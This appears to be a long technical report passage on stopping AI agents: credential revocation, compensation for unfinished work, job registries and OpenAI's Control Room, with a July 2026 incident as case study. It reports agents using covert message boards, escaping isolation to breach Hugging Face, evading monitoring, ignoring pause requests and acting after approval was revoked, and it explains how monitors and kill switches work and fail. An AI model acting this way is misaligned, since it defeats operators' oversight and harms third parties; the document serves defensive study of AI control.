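The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, has a common format for such notifications called the Shared Signals Framework. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper written for the foundation, recommends it for spreading revocations in near real time. The paper also describes a newer protocol in which the issuer sends a service a direct command, such as "Unauthorize", to end an account's session. But it calls revocation for chains of agents a "largely unsolved" problem.

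Liu, Yu and Zhang tested what a successful notification proves. They used Keycloak, an open-source identity server, and eight gateways, which allow or deny an agent's tool calls. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then added a firewall rule that cut one receiver off from its gateways and left everything else working.

The receiver still acknowledged the revocation and saved it, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But the four gateways behind it received 112 of the test's 225 calls and allowed them all, and all 112 took effect. This happened in all 60 rounds, on two separately built sets of machines. Without the fault, the gateways denied every call.

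The share of calls that got through depends entirely on how the researchers divided the calls, and gateways could not be expected to act on revocations they never received. The finding that Keycloak's records looked the same with and without the fault is more useful, because it means an operator needs confirmation from each gateway, and preferably a check that nothing has changed in the systems behind it.

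The researchers also ran an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks and revoked its access after its first tool call. When delivery worked, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways denied all of them. With the fault, it made 344 more calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or a database. The agent rarely completed its tasks, so a more capable agent might do either more or less in the same time.

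Polling for revocations doesn't fix this fault. Keycloak supports polling, and it worked in a separate test, but Keycloak treats an event as finished once a receiver has acknowledged it, so later polls won't return it. Short token lifetimes do help, because expiry doesn't depend on a message. It therefore seems better to add notifications to short-lived tokens than to rely on notifications and make tokens last longer.

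### Credentials that outlive the original

When an orchestrator delegates work, each subagent usually needs its own credential. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* compares two ways to provide one. In OAuth's token exchange, the orchestrator requests a token with fewer permissions from the issuer. This adds a delay, but the issuer can track and cancel every token. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the orchestrator can make a more restricted copy of its own token offline. This is faster, but there is no clear way to send a revocation down the chain of delegation.

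An agent may also use a token to obtain a longer-lived credential. Suppose the company uses self-contained tokens and the operator revokes the 16:00 token at 16:05. At 16:14 the payer presents the token to a reporting service, which still accepts it and opens an eight-hour session. The token expires a minute later, but the session lasts until 00:14. In the worst case, access now continues for the token's remaining lifetime plus the full lifetime of any credential the agent can obtain with it. A service can prevent this by making the new credential expire no later than the one the agent presented.

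*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a 2026 proposal in which a subagent's credentials work only while its parent keeps proving that it is running. Under this scheme, killing the orchestrator in the accounts-payable example would have cut off all three subagents shortly afterwards. The proof shows only that the parent is running, so a faulty orchestrator that nobody has killed would keep its subagents authorised.

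### Copied keys and borrowed accounts

Most agent credentials are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has a copy, and copies may be in configuration files or on contractors' systems. Cancelling an API key at the service that issued it disables every copy at once, but the operator has to know that the key exists. Many API keys have no expiry date, so a key the operator overlooks can keep working indefinitely. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware, as passkeys do for people, so that the agent can use a key but can't copy it.

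An agent might connect to an MCP server that uses its own credential to reach GitHub. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that the MCP standard doesn't yet fully specify this second connection, so developers often build their own. If the operator revokes the agent's token, the server should refuse the agent's new requests, but it keeps its access to GitHub and can finish any work it has already started.

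An agent that operates a web browser may have no token of its own to revoke, because it works in an account that a person has already logged in to. The website can hardly distinguish the agent from that person. To cut off the agent, the operator has to end the person's session, which locks the person out too.

### Limiting what a stale credential can do

A company can also limit how much an agent can do before revocation takes effect. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes. If the payer's token allowed only five payments, the payer could make no more than five, however long revocation took.

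Such limits are harder to enforce across several agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. Retries can also exceed the limit if the first purchase went through but the confirmation was lost. The services need a shared record of how much of the limit remains, and that record should count a purchase with an unknown outcome as possibly complete.

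*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that reduces authority each time one agent delegates to another. A subagent gets only the permissions that both its parent's authority and its own role allow. It also inherits every ban on combining actions, such as reading confidential files and then sending email outside the company. Limits on irreversible actions pass down the chain along with the amount already used. Muruaga proves that under these rules a subagent can never reach more than its parent could. The proof compares one subagent with its parent, so it doesn't cover two subagents that together exceed a limit.

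Muruaga tested the system against a fully compromised model by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for hijacked agents, data theft fell from 75–100% of cases to none. Across the evaluation, a check that each action fits the declared task reduced destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. These results suggest that an agent awaiting revocation could do much less harm, though they don't measure how quickly revocation works.

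Removing each permission as soon as the agent no longer needs it also leaves less for an emergency revocation to do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, built PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. An agent that needs an extra file asks for it and receives a temporary handle. PORTICO cancels the handle when a trusted event, such as the tests passing, shows that the subtask is over. The agent can't extend its access by claiming it needs more time.

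Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Test | Late uses that succeeded with PORTICO | Late uses that succeeded without withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a file | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing to a file, in a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Files, version control and network, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

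The perfect split confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but the tests are too few and too targeted to show how often agents misuse old permissions. In one supplementary set of 42 runs on real software projects, agents finished all 42 when they kept their permissions and 31 with PORTICO. Some tasks failed because PORTICO withdrew access too early and the agent had no approved way to get it back.

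*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight commercial agents and found that a user's approval can also remain usable after the situation that justified it has changed. Tests on three agent systems confirmed that an old approval could authorise a new action. Matching approvals to actions more precisely reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### Accepted requests and issuer outages

Revocation doesn't recall a request that a service has already accepted, such as the $18,400 payment. PORTICO has a similar limit because its guarantee assumes that requests arrive one at a time. If requests overlap, a call that PORTICO has already allowed can finish after the withdrawal unless the system checks the handle again immediately before the action.

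Revoking an agent's credential can make an already accepted request harder to stop. If no other credential gives access to the resulting task, the operator can no longer check its status or request its cancellation. The operator should have a separate credential with that access before revoking the agent's.

Short-lived credentials, like leases, make every agent depend on the issuer. Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs* reports that Certbot, which maintains certificates for more than 31 million websites, renews a certificate when a third of its lifetime remains, or half if the lifetime is under ten days. If the issuer goes down when renewal is due, it has that remaining time to recover before the site's certificate expires. The table applies the same rule to the 15-minute token and compares it with asking the issuer every time.

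| Credential | Longest use after a theft if revocation fails | Outage it survives if the issuer fails when renewal is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day certificate | 90 days | 30 days |
| 160-hour certificate | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Token that the service checks at every use | Until the token expires | None |

A company that chooses 15-minute tokens has seven and a half minutes, at any hour, to repair a failed issuer or switch to a spare before its agents lose access.

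## Transaction models for winding down unfinished work

Killing a process or revoking its credential can interrupt a job halfway through. A transfer that stops between the debit and the credit leaves the money in neither account, like the $400 in the killed-thread example. Or suppose a program is converting a customer database to a new format, and the operator stops it at record 40,000 of 100,000. Neither the old nor the new software can then read the whole database. In both cases, a slightly slower stop would have left less to repair.

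### Halting, draining and compensating

Halting ends work immediately, whatever stage it has reached. Draining lets current work finish but starts no new work. Compensating means taking further actions to offset what the work has already done. In AISI's Inspect program, the "cancel" command interrupts a running task, while the "drain" command lets current test items finish without starting new ones.

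Draining suits maintenance, when the work is sound and the operator only wants to free the machine. The grace periods in systemd and Kubernetes are short drains with a forced kill at the end. Draining is a bad response to a fault in the work. In the accounts-payable deployment, a drain at 16:05 would let the subagents finish the invoices they already had, including the duplicates. A drain without a time limit lasts as long as the longest task, so an agent could delay the shutdown by prolonging its task.

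For a misbehaving agent, it usually makes more sense to halt the agent and then have something else deal with what it left unfinished.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to wind down unfinished work in databases. Long transactions were holding records that shorter ones needed, so the paper suggested splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

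Each step T has a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

A saga's compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The program that manages the saga has to treat an operator's stop as a failed step, even though it isn't one. That program also has to keep running after the stop, so it can't be part of the orchestrator.

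Compensating for a completed step doesn't undo all its effects. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and other programs may already have acted on the intermediate state. If $6,200 leaves a company's main account for two minutes, a payroll program might reject a salary payment in the meantime.

### A supplier payment, stopped at each step

Suppose the accounts-payable deployment pays a genuine $6,200 invoice in five steps, and the operator halts it just after one of them.

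| Step | Compensating step | What a halt after this step leaves | What the wind-down should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark the invoice "in payment" | Clear the mark | Later runs skip the invoice, so the supplier never gets paid | Clear the mark |
| 2. Move $6,200 from the main account to a payments account | Move it back | The money has left the main account but hasn't reached the supplier | Move the money back, then clear the mark |
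| 3. Have the bank pay the supplier | Ask the supplier for a refund | The supplier has the money, but the invoice still looks unpaid | Complete steps 4 and 5 |
| 4. Record the invoice as paid | Reverse the entry | The supplier may not know which invoice the money is for | Complete step 5 |
| 5. Email the supplier a payment notice | None | Nothing unfinished | Nothing |

After step 3, only going forward makes sense. A refund needs the supplier's agreement and may take days, while the two remaining steps take seconds. Even if the payment was a duplicate, the company should record it before asking for the money back, since otherwise its books won't show that anything is missing.

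Nothing can undo step 5. The company can send a correction, but the supplier may already have acted on the first email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions before an agent runs, according to whether compensation is possible, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't be compensated. Developers can also put such actions as late in the sequence as possible, so that most stops come before them.

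### Idempotency keys

A stop can also come in the middle of a step. Suppose the payment worker sends its instruction to the bank and the operator kills the worker before the reply arrives. Nobody at the company knows whether the bank has paid. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice, but not resending it could leave the supplier unpaid.

An idempotency key solves this. It is an identifier that a program attaches to a request so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. If the bank has already handled a payment with the key "invoice 2207", it returns the original result and doesn't pay again. If it has no record of the key, it makes the payment. The clean-up can therefore safely repeat the instruction if the payment should still go through. If the payment should not go through, the clean-up should check its status with the bank instead.

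The worker has to save the key before it sends the request, and the bank has to store it for as long as the worker might retry. If the bank deletes keys after a day, it will treat a later retry as a new payment. Compensating steps need keys as well, because a clean-up program that crashes and restarts could otherwise move the $6,200 back twice. Keys would also prevent some of the double execution that Khan found when LangGraph resumes a run.

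### Why two-phase commit can get stuck

Two-phase commit makes several databases change together or not at all. A coordinator first sends each database a request to prepare. A database that votes yes locks the records involved and must then accept either outcome. If every database votes yes, the coordinator sends them all a commit command. Otherwise, it sends them all an abort command.

Suppose the orchestrator is the coordinator for step 2, and the two accounts are in separate databases. Both databases vote yes, and then the operator kills the orchestrator. The main account's database can't safely abort by itself, because the orchestrator may already have sent the other database a commit instruction. It can't safely commit either, because it has no record of how the other database voted. Both databases keep their records locked until somebody recovers the orchestrator's decision, and any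 other program that needs those records has to wait.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives this risk of blocking as one reason to prefer sagas for agents. Companies that need two-phase commit can reduce the risk by running the coordinator outside the deployment, so that it keeps running when the agents are stopped. They can also copy the coordinator's decisions to several machines, as in the consensus methods that Gray and Lamport compared with two-phase commit.

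### Transactions for language-model agents

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, pairs each of an agent's operations with a compensating one. It also keeps a record, stored outside the model, of what has happened and which operations depend on which. In March 2025 they gave four scheduling problems to four models. In one problem, after a 1:00 p.m. traffic alert, DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set out for the airport, which he had already reached at 12:40.

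A model that loses track of completed actions can't reliably reverse them, so keeping the record outside the model seems sensible. But the evidence for SagaLLM itself is thin. The paper gives example schedules but no success rates, and the tests didn't involve cancelling real bookings.

Other systems hold back actions that compensation can't reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between agents and their tools that carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the job aborts. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending emails, until the job is ready to commit, and discards them if the job aborts. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that similarly holds actions affecting the outside world in an outbox, and tries reversible changes on a separate copy first.

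Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with a job that had to abort before its email went out. They ran it 500 times with each method, using five causes of failure.

| Method | Emails sent despite the abort |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying | 200 of 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 of 500 |
| No transactions | 500 of 500 |
| Atomix, with the email misclassified | 300 of 500 |

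Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Two older methods also scored zero, but they needed more code for each tool. The saga result is unsurprising, because no compensation can unsend an email. The last row is more worrying, because a company with hundreds of tools will probably misclassify some of them. The five causes didn't include an operator's stop, although a veto just before the commit is similar.

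In a separate test, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 simulated retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. It finished 17 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoint restoration, and at most two with any other method. The small difference between Atomix and checkpoints suggests that Atomix's main advantage over them is the gate.

The gate can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both fail. If a bank payment and an email are both waiting, the email can fail after the payment has gone through. Preventing this would require something like two-phase commit between the bank and the mail server, which ordinary outside services don't offer.

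### Checking authority at the moment of action

Agents often read an approval, prepare a request and send it later, and somebody may withdraw the approval in the meantime. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization. In the same indivisible step as making the change, the service checks that a live approval covers that exact change and that the facts the approval was based on are still true.

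Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a ticket. The prompt told the agents to make the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a condition. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often agents completed the task without authority when the service itself did not check.

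| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's API refused some of the requests. The agent could not have detected some of the changes in the "no signal" runs, so that column doesn't measure disobedience. The notice made a large difference for the three strongest models, but it can arrive too late. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures in the runs with a notice happened because Qwen sent the change together with the preparation, before the notice could reach it.

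When the service did check, no unauthorised change went through, but this result was guaranteed because the service and the test's scoring used the same rule. Santos-Grueiro also timed the system against a more direct check enforcing the same policy. The system took less than a millisecond longer on average, and the whole path, including the checks, took about 50 milliseconds.

In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the result after the test had silently revoked their approval. All 12 attempts changed the production code without a check on that approval, but none did with the check in place. In 11 of the 12 runs with the check, the agent then published to a staging area, where software is tried out before release. It had separate permission to do so, and its instructions named staging as the fallback.

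### Who may clean up after the stop

If the operator withdraws the deployment's authority just after step 2, commit-time checks will block new payments, but they will also block the transfer that returns the $6,200. Some authority therefore has to remain after the stop, and a misbehaving agent could use it.

If agents cleaned up their own unfinished work, almost any action could pass as clean-up. For example, a refund is a payment, so an agent that chooses where refunds go can send money anywhere. An agent could also keep finding more to clean up and never finish.

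Unfinished work is usually handled by a separate, fixed clean-up program with narrow permissions and a deadline. For the accounts-payable deployment, people would write and review this program in advance, and it would contain no language model. It would work from a log that the agents can't edit, using a credential that doesn't depend on theirs. It could return each payment only once, only to the account the money came from, and for no more than the logged amount. It could also finish steps 4 and 5 for payments that the bank confirms, but it couldn't start other programs. If its credential lapsed at 16:35, a person would take over whatever remained.

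The deadline could interrupt a transfer, so the program should check the time and start only steps it can finish. A misbehaving agent could still influence the clean-up by choosing what to leave unfinished. If it began thousands of small transfers just before the stop, the program might run out of time. Limiting the number of open transfers would help.

Santos-Grueiro tested a limited form of authority that outlasts a revocation. When one service holds the approval and another makes the change, the first issues a single-use reservation for that exact change. The reservation stays valid until it expires, even after a revocation. About 96% of changes finished within a 100-millisecond limit when 16 workers ran as separate processes and changed different records, but almost none did when the workers shared one process. A clean-up deadline therefore has to be based on measurements of the real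 system under load. Santos-Grueiro didn't test issuer outages or recovery across several machines.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) built the closest thing to a tested clean-up program, a recovery manager described in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*. The manager runs outside the agent's reasoning and logs every tool call. When a call fails, the manager retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally reverses the logged actions.

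In the hardest test, an agent booked flights for three people and the third booking always failed, so the first two had to be cancelled. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the recovery manager left a clean state in two of three runs. SagaLLM did so in one. An agent without the manager failed all three runs, even when its prompt asked it to recover from failures. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every method, including the recovery manager, failed all three runs.

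Three runs are too few to rank the methods, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code themselves. The manager also didn't run entirely on fixed rules, because in this test a language model chose which action would cancel which. If the manager finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be a dangerous default in a shutdown. It would be safer to report the action as unresolved.

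Another test supports setting a deadline. With no limit on attempts, SagaLLM got stuck in a loop and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped.

None of these tests involved an agent trying to exploit the clean-up, or a clean-up program with narrow permissions working to a deadline after an operator's stop. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and that none measured how well a system reverses its tools' effects once the authority behind them has lapsed.

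## Incident reports from 2026 and the job registries built afterwards

Every method described so far for stopping work requires the operator to know what is running and which parts belong together. OpenAI did not know this in July 2026, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face and kept working for six more days before OpenAI began to stop them. In November, OpenAI announced a central registry of its research jobs that can cut a job off from its model.

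### The July 2026 incident as a shutdown problem

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but agents in separate runs began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

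The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advise that stopping it is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
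| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert starts an investigation, and OpenAI begins stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and takes its first containment measures |

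OpenAI discovered the suspicious activity on 19 July and its connection to Hugging Face on 20 July. By then the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days.

The alert on 27 June came 22 days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. The staff who responded traced it to the right evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance. If OpenAI had kept a shared record for each evaluation, with past alerts attached, those leaders might have found the earlier warning.

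The measures on 5 July worked only until the evaluations resumed, when agents built a new message board that needed no login. Revoking their credentials couldn't prevent this. The models behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed, and they may have learned to look for such channels. Lu recommends that evaluators review any saved state before they restart a test, which in this case probably included the models themselves.

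A recursive shutdown wouldn't have helped much either. The 1,200 agents had no common orchestrator, so following parent-child links from one agent would not have led to the agents in other runs. Ending one run also left its discoveries on the board. On 10 July, for example, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials there, which agents in later evaluations could use. The agents shared the evaluation, the server and, for most of the activity, the model.

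OpenAI first dealt with the active ExploitGym runs, then quarantined the weights (the trained parameters) of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It also delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which train models by rewarding successful attempts.

The agents were also running some of their work on other people's computers. One agent complained on the board that another's programs on Hugging Face servers were reporting back every one to three minutes and had not paused when asked.

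### What a registry has to record

A registry is a central record of running tasks, agents and scheduled jobs. Lu proposes that evaluators record all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, along with the permissions it uses. A shutdown controller then works through these records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The agents must not be able to edit the records.

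For the accounts-payable deployment, the orchestrator's entry might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | Use during a shutdown at 16:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Run 41 | The stop command applies to this run and no other |
| Owner | Finance operations, with an on-call number | The operator knows whom to call |
| Parent | Nightly invoice job | The operator can find what would start the next run |
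| Credentials | Payment token issued at 16:00, and the right to fetch more | The operator can revoke both |
| Schedules | New run at 02:00 | The operator can disable it |
| Outside requests | Shipment release, accepted at 16:04, with the supplier's reference number | The operator can ask the supplier to cancel |

The operator finds the three subagents by searching for entries that list run 41 as their parent. The queued payment needs an entry too, because the payment worker runs separately and has its own credential.

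The July incident is a reason for job registries to record each job's model and task, and to make every field searchable. An operator could then stop all the agents using a particular model or credential, even if none of them started another.

Credentials help identify which workload made a request only if each workload has its own. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so the credential alone couldn't tell them apart. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads.

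A program should write its registry entry before it starts a task, for the same reason that a payment worker saves its idempotency key before contacting the bank. If it starts the task first and then crashes, the task may run without an entry, which is much harder to deal with than an entry for a task that never started.

A registry may also list a job as stopped when it is not. Sanjeet (2025), a user of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, reported that a background job marked as cancelled appeared as completed a few minutes later, with its full response available. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum called this a known limitation. This is a single report, but it illustrates why Lu wants an independent verifier to look for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after a shutdown.

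### Making registration a condition of running

People forget to update lists, and an agent may have no reason to update them. A registry is more likely to be complete if jobs can't run without an entry.

Cloudflare (2024), an internet infrastructure company, described such a system for its servers. Its engineers had assigned work to servers in text files of up to 80,000 lines. Cloudflare replaced these files with Zinc, a central inventory that its configuration software reads to find out what each server should run, so engineers have to change the inventory to give a server new work. Each user has their own account with permissions for their job, and changes require approval.

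Zinc keeps track of machines and the work assigned to them, not of the tasks an AI agent creates while it runs. To cover those tasks, the operator could require a program to register before it receives computing power, model output or credentials. Each requirement leaves different gaps. A rule on model output covers every agent that needs a model to plan its next step, but it misses a simple script that an agent has scheduled. A rule on computing power would catch that script if it ran on the operator's machines. Neither rule would catch a program on someone else's server, but a rule on credentials might, if the program needed one from the operator.

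### How OpenAI's Control Room works

OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research inference workload, meaning every research job that runs a trained model to produce output.

ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) goes through the process:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. The request links the job to an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
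2. Control Room records the job and returns the identifier.
3. The job attaches the identifier to each request for model output.
4. Before answering a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The next time an engine checks, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

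The job's own code doesn't have to cooperate with the stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers this code a poor place for safety controls because many teams write it and it changes often. The inference layer has fewer, more uniform routes through it. Controls there come close to complete mediation of model output, but not of the actions the output leads to.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because engines reuse recent answers from Control Room, as some services do with token checks. If a job makes 50 requests a second, reusing an answer for 35 seconds spares an engine about 1,750 checks, but the engine can also keep serving the job for that long after a stop. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. It could have engines check every time, or have Control Room notify them to discard a saved answer, but with the second option stops would again depend on notifications arriving.

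A check before each request also doesn't interrupt a response already in progress, so a 35-second maximum holds only if engines cut off long responses or responses finish quickly.

Control Room fails closed, so an outage blocks model output until the service recovers. At launch this applied only to frontier research, meaning work on the most advanced models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI planned to extend it to the remaining research within days. The Insider also reports that OpenAI continually looks for models running outside the system. Without these searches, anyone could avoid the registry by running a copy of a model on an engine that skipped the check.

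### What Control Room leaves running

Stopping a job in Control Room cuts off the agent's model output, so the agent can't plan new steps. The job's code keeps running, including any programs the agent has already written, and can still finish a calculation, write files or carry out an instruction that the model gave it earlier.

Suppose the accounts-payable deployment had a similar registry and the operator marked run 41 as stopped at 16:05. By 16:05:35 the three subagents could no longer get model output. Until the token expired, though, their code could still submit any payments it had already prepared. The queued payment would also go out, because the payment worker doesn't need a model. The nightly job would start a new orchestrator, which would register as run 42 and receive permission to continue unless the operator had also blocked new runs. The supplier's agent uses the supplier's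 model, so the stop wouldn't affect it.

Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models it serves to customers. A company that uses a model through a provider could build its own version by sending all model requests through one gateway and refusing any that lack a current run identifier. It would also have to keep the provider's API key in the gateway so agents couldn't contact the provider directly.

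The only evidence for Control Room is OpenAI's own description and news reports based on it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design is a sensible way to stop model output across many teams' code, but OpenAI has not shown that it always does so within 35 seconds, especially during an attack or a partial outage.

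### Detection, decision and propagation

The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order to stop. Someone, or some monitoring system, must first notice the problem and decide to act, so

stopping time = detection time + decision time + propagation time

Detection took most of the time between 8 and 19 July. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behavior for those evaluations. It has since expanded them. Classifiers that need little compute check a model's internal activity for warning signs and pass suspicious cases, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a second model that reads the agent's reasoning and tool use. If that model also finds a problem, an investigating agent examines the full history and can alert a person.

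OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. OpenAI had also used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behavior, so the replay was probably an easier test than a new incident would be.

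An incident in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models, and resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

How quickly staff decide to pause an activity depends partly on the rules they follow. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced a rule that teams receiving an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and still let the run continue. Under a similar rule for security alerts, they would have been expected to pause it, because the alert wasn't false.

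Suppose the accounts-payable company had the same detection time as OpenAI did in September, the same limit on decisions and the same maximum delay in Control Room. Its faulty payer submits one payment every 20 seconds.

| Stage | Time | Payments submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 minutes | 45 |
| Decision | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 90 |
| Propagation | Up to 35 seconds | Up to 2 |

Propagation accounts for 35 seconds of the total 45 minutes and 35 seconds, or just over 1%. Eliminating that delay would prevent at most two payments, while halving the decision time would prevent 45.

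A system can also pause the work first and let a person decide afterwards. OpenAI describes a monitor that pauses a long-running session and alerts the user, who can continue the work if the alert was false. In the example, the payer would then submit at most 47 payments instead of 137. However, slow decisions would delay legitimate work after every false alarm. Pausing first seems worthwhile for payments, but not for a job that can't safely stop halfway.

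The Insider reports that the monitor watching a training run can trigger Control Room to stop the run without waiting for a person. This nearly eliminates the decision time, but the automatic stop is only as reliable as the monitor, so the monitor's unpublished false-alarm rate matters more.

### How much of the work is monitored

After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all use of its Astra model with tools. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI also monitored all internal use of Codex, its coding product, and most workloads of models it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

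OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that monitoring covers most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" is hard to interpret without a total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI said monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored, but not what share of its total computing is monitored.

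A registry can supply the total number of jobs needed to calculate monitoring coverage. If it lists 5,000 jobs and the monitoring system has recent records for 4,600 of them, coverage is 92% and the operator has the names of the 400 jobs to investigate. But the percentage doesn't account for jobs missing from both systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that some workloads launched by OpenAI's agents ran without monitoring, and that OpenAI plans to automatically terminate any workload that lacks an adequate safety case for its monitoring.

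### Registries for agents in ordinary companies

Few companies have a single layer that all their agents must pass through. One team may run agents on the company's own servers, another may use agents built into an office product, and an employee may have connected another agent to their email account. The company needs an inventory that combines records from all these sources, which probably use different names for the same agent.

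A common identifier would make this easier. It should identify the run, not just the product, because "the invoice agent" could mean 40 runs, only one of which is faulty. Requests to other companies should also include it. If the shipment request in the accounts-payable example included "run 41", the operator could ask the supplier to cancel everything from that run. Without it, the supplier might know only which company's account made the request, and cancelling everything from that account would also cancel legitimate orders.

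Any program that learns a run's identifier can copy it, so a service that acts on identifiers needs to verify them, for example through a digital signature or a credential unique to the run. Otherwise, a faulty agent could send requests under another run's identifier and continue after its own run had been stopped.

Scheduled jobs are easy to overlook, and they can also lose their owners. An employee might set up an agent to send a report on the first of each month and then leave the company. A registry can handle this by giving each schedule a lease, which stops the job unless a named person renews it every few months. People will forget to renew some useful jobs, and an annual tax job could lapse months before anyone missed it, so the registry should warn the owner's team before stopping a job.

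### Estimating how many tasks are missing

An operator can estimate how many tasks are missing from a registry by comparing it with a list from another source, such as the credential issuer's records. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

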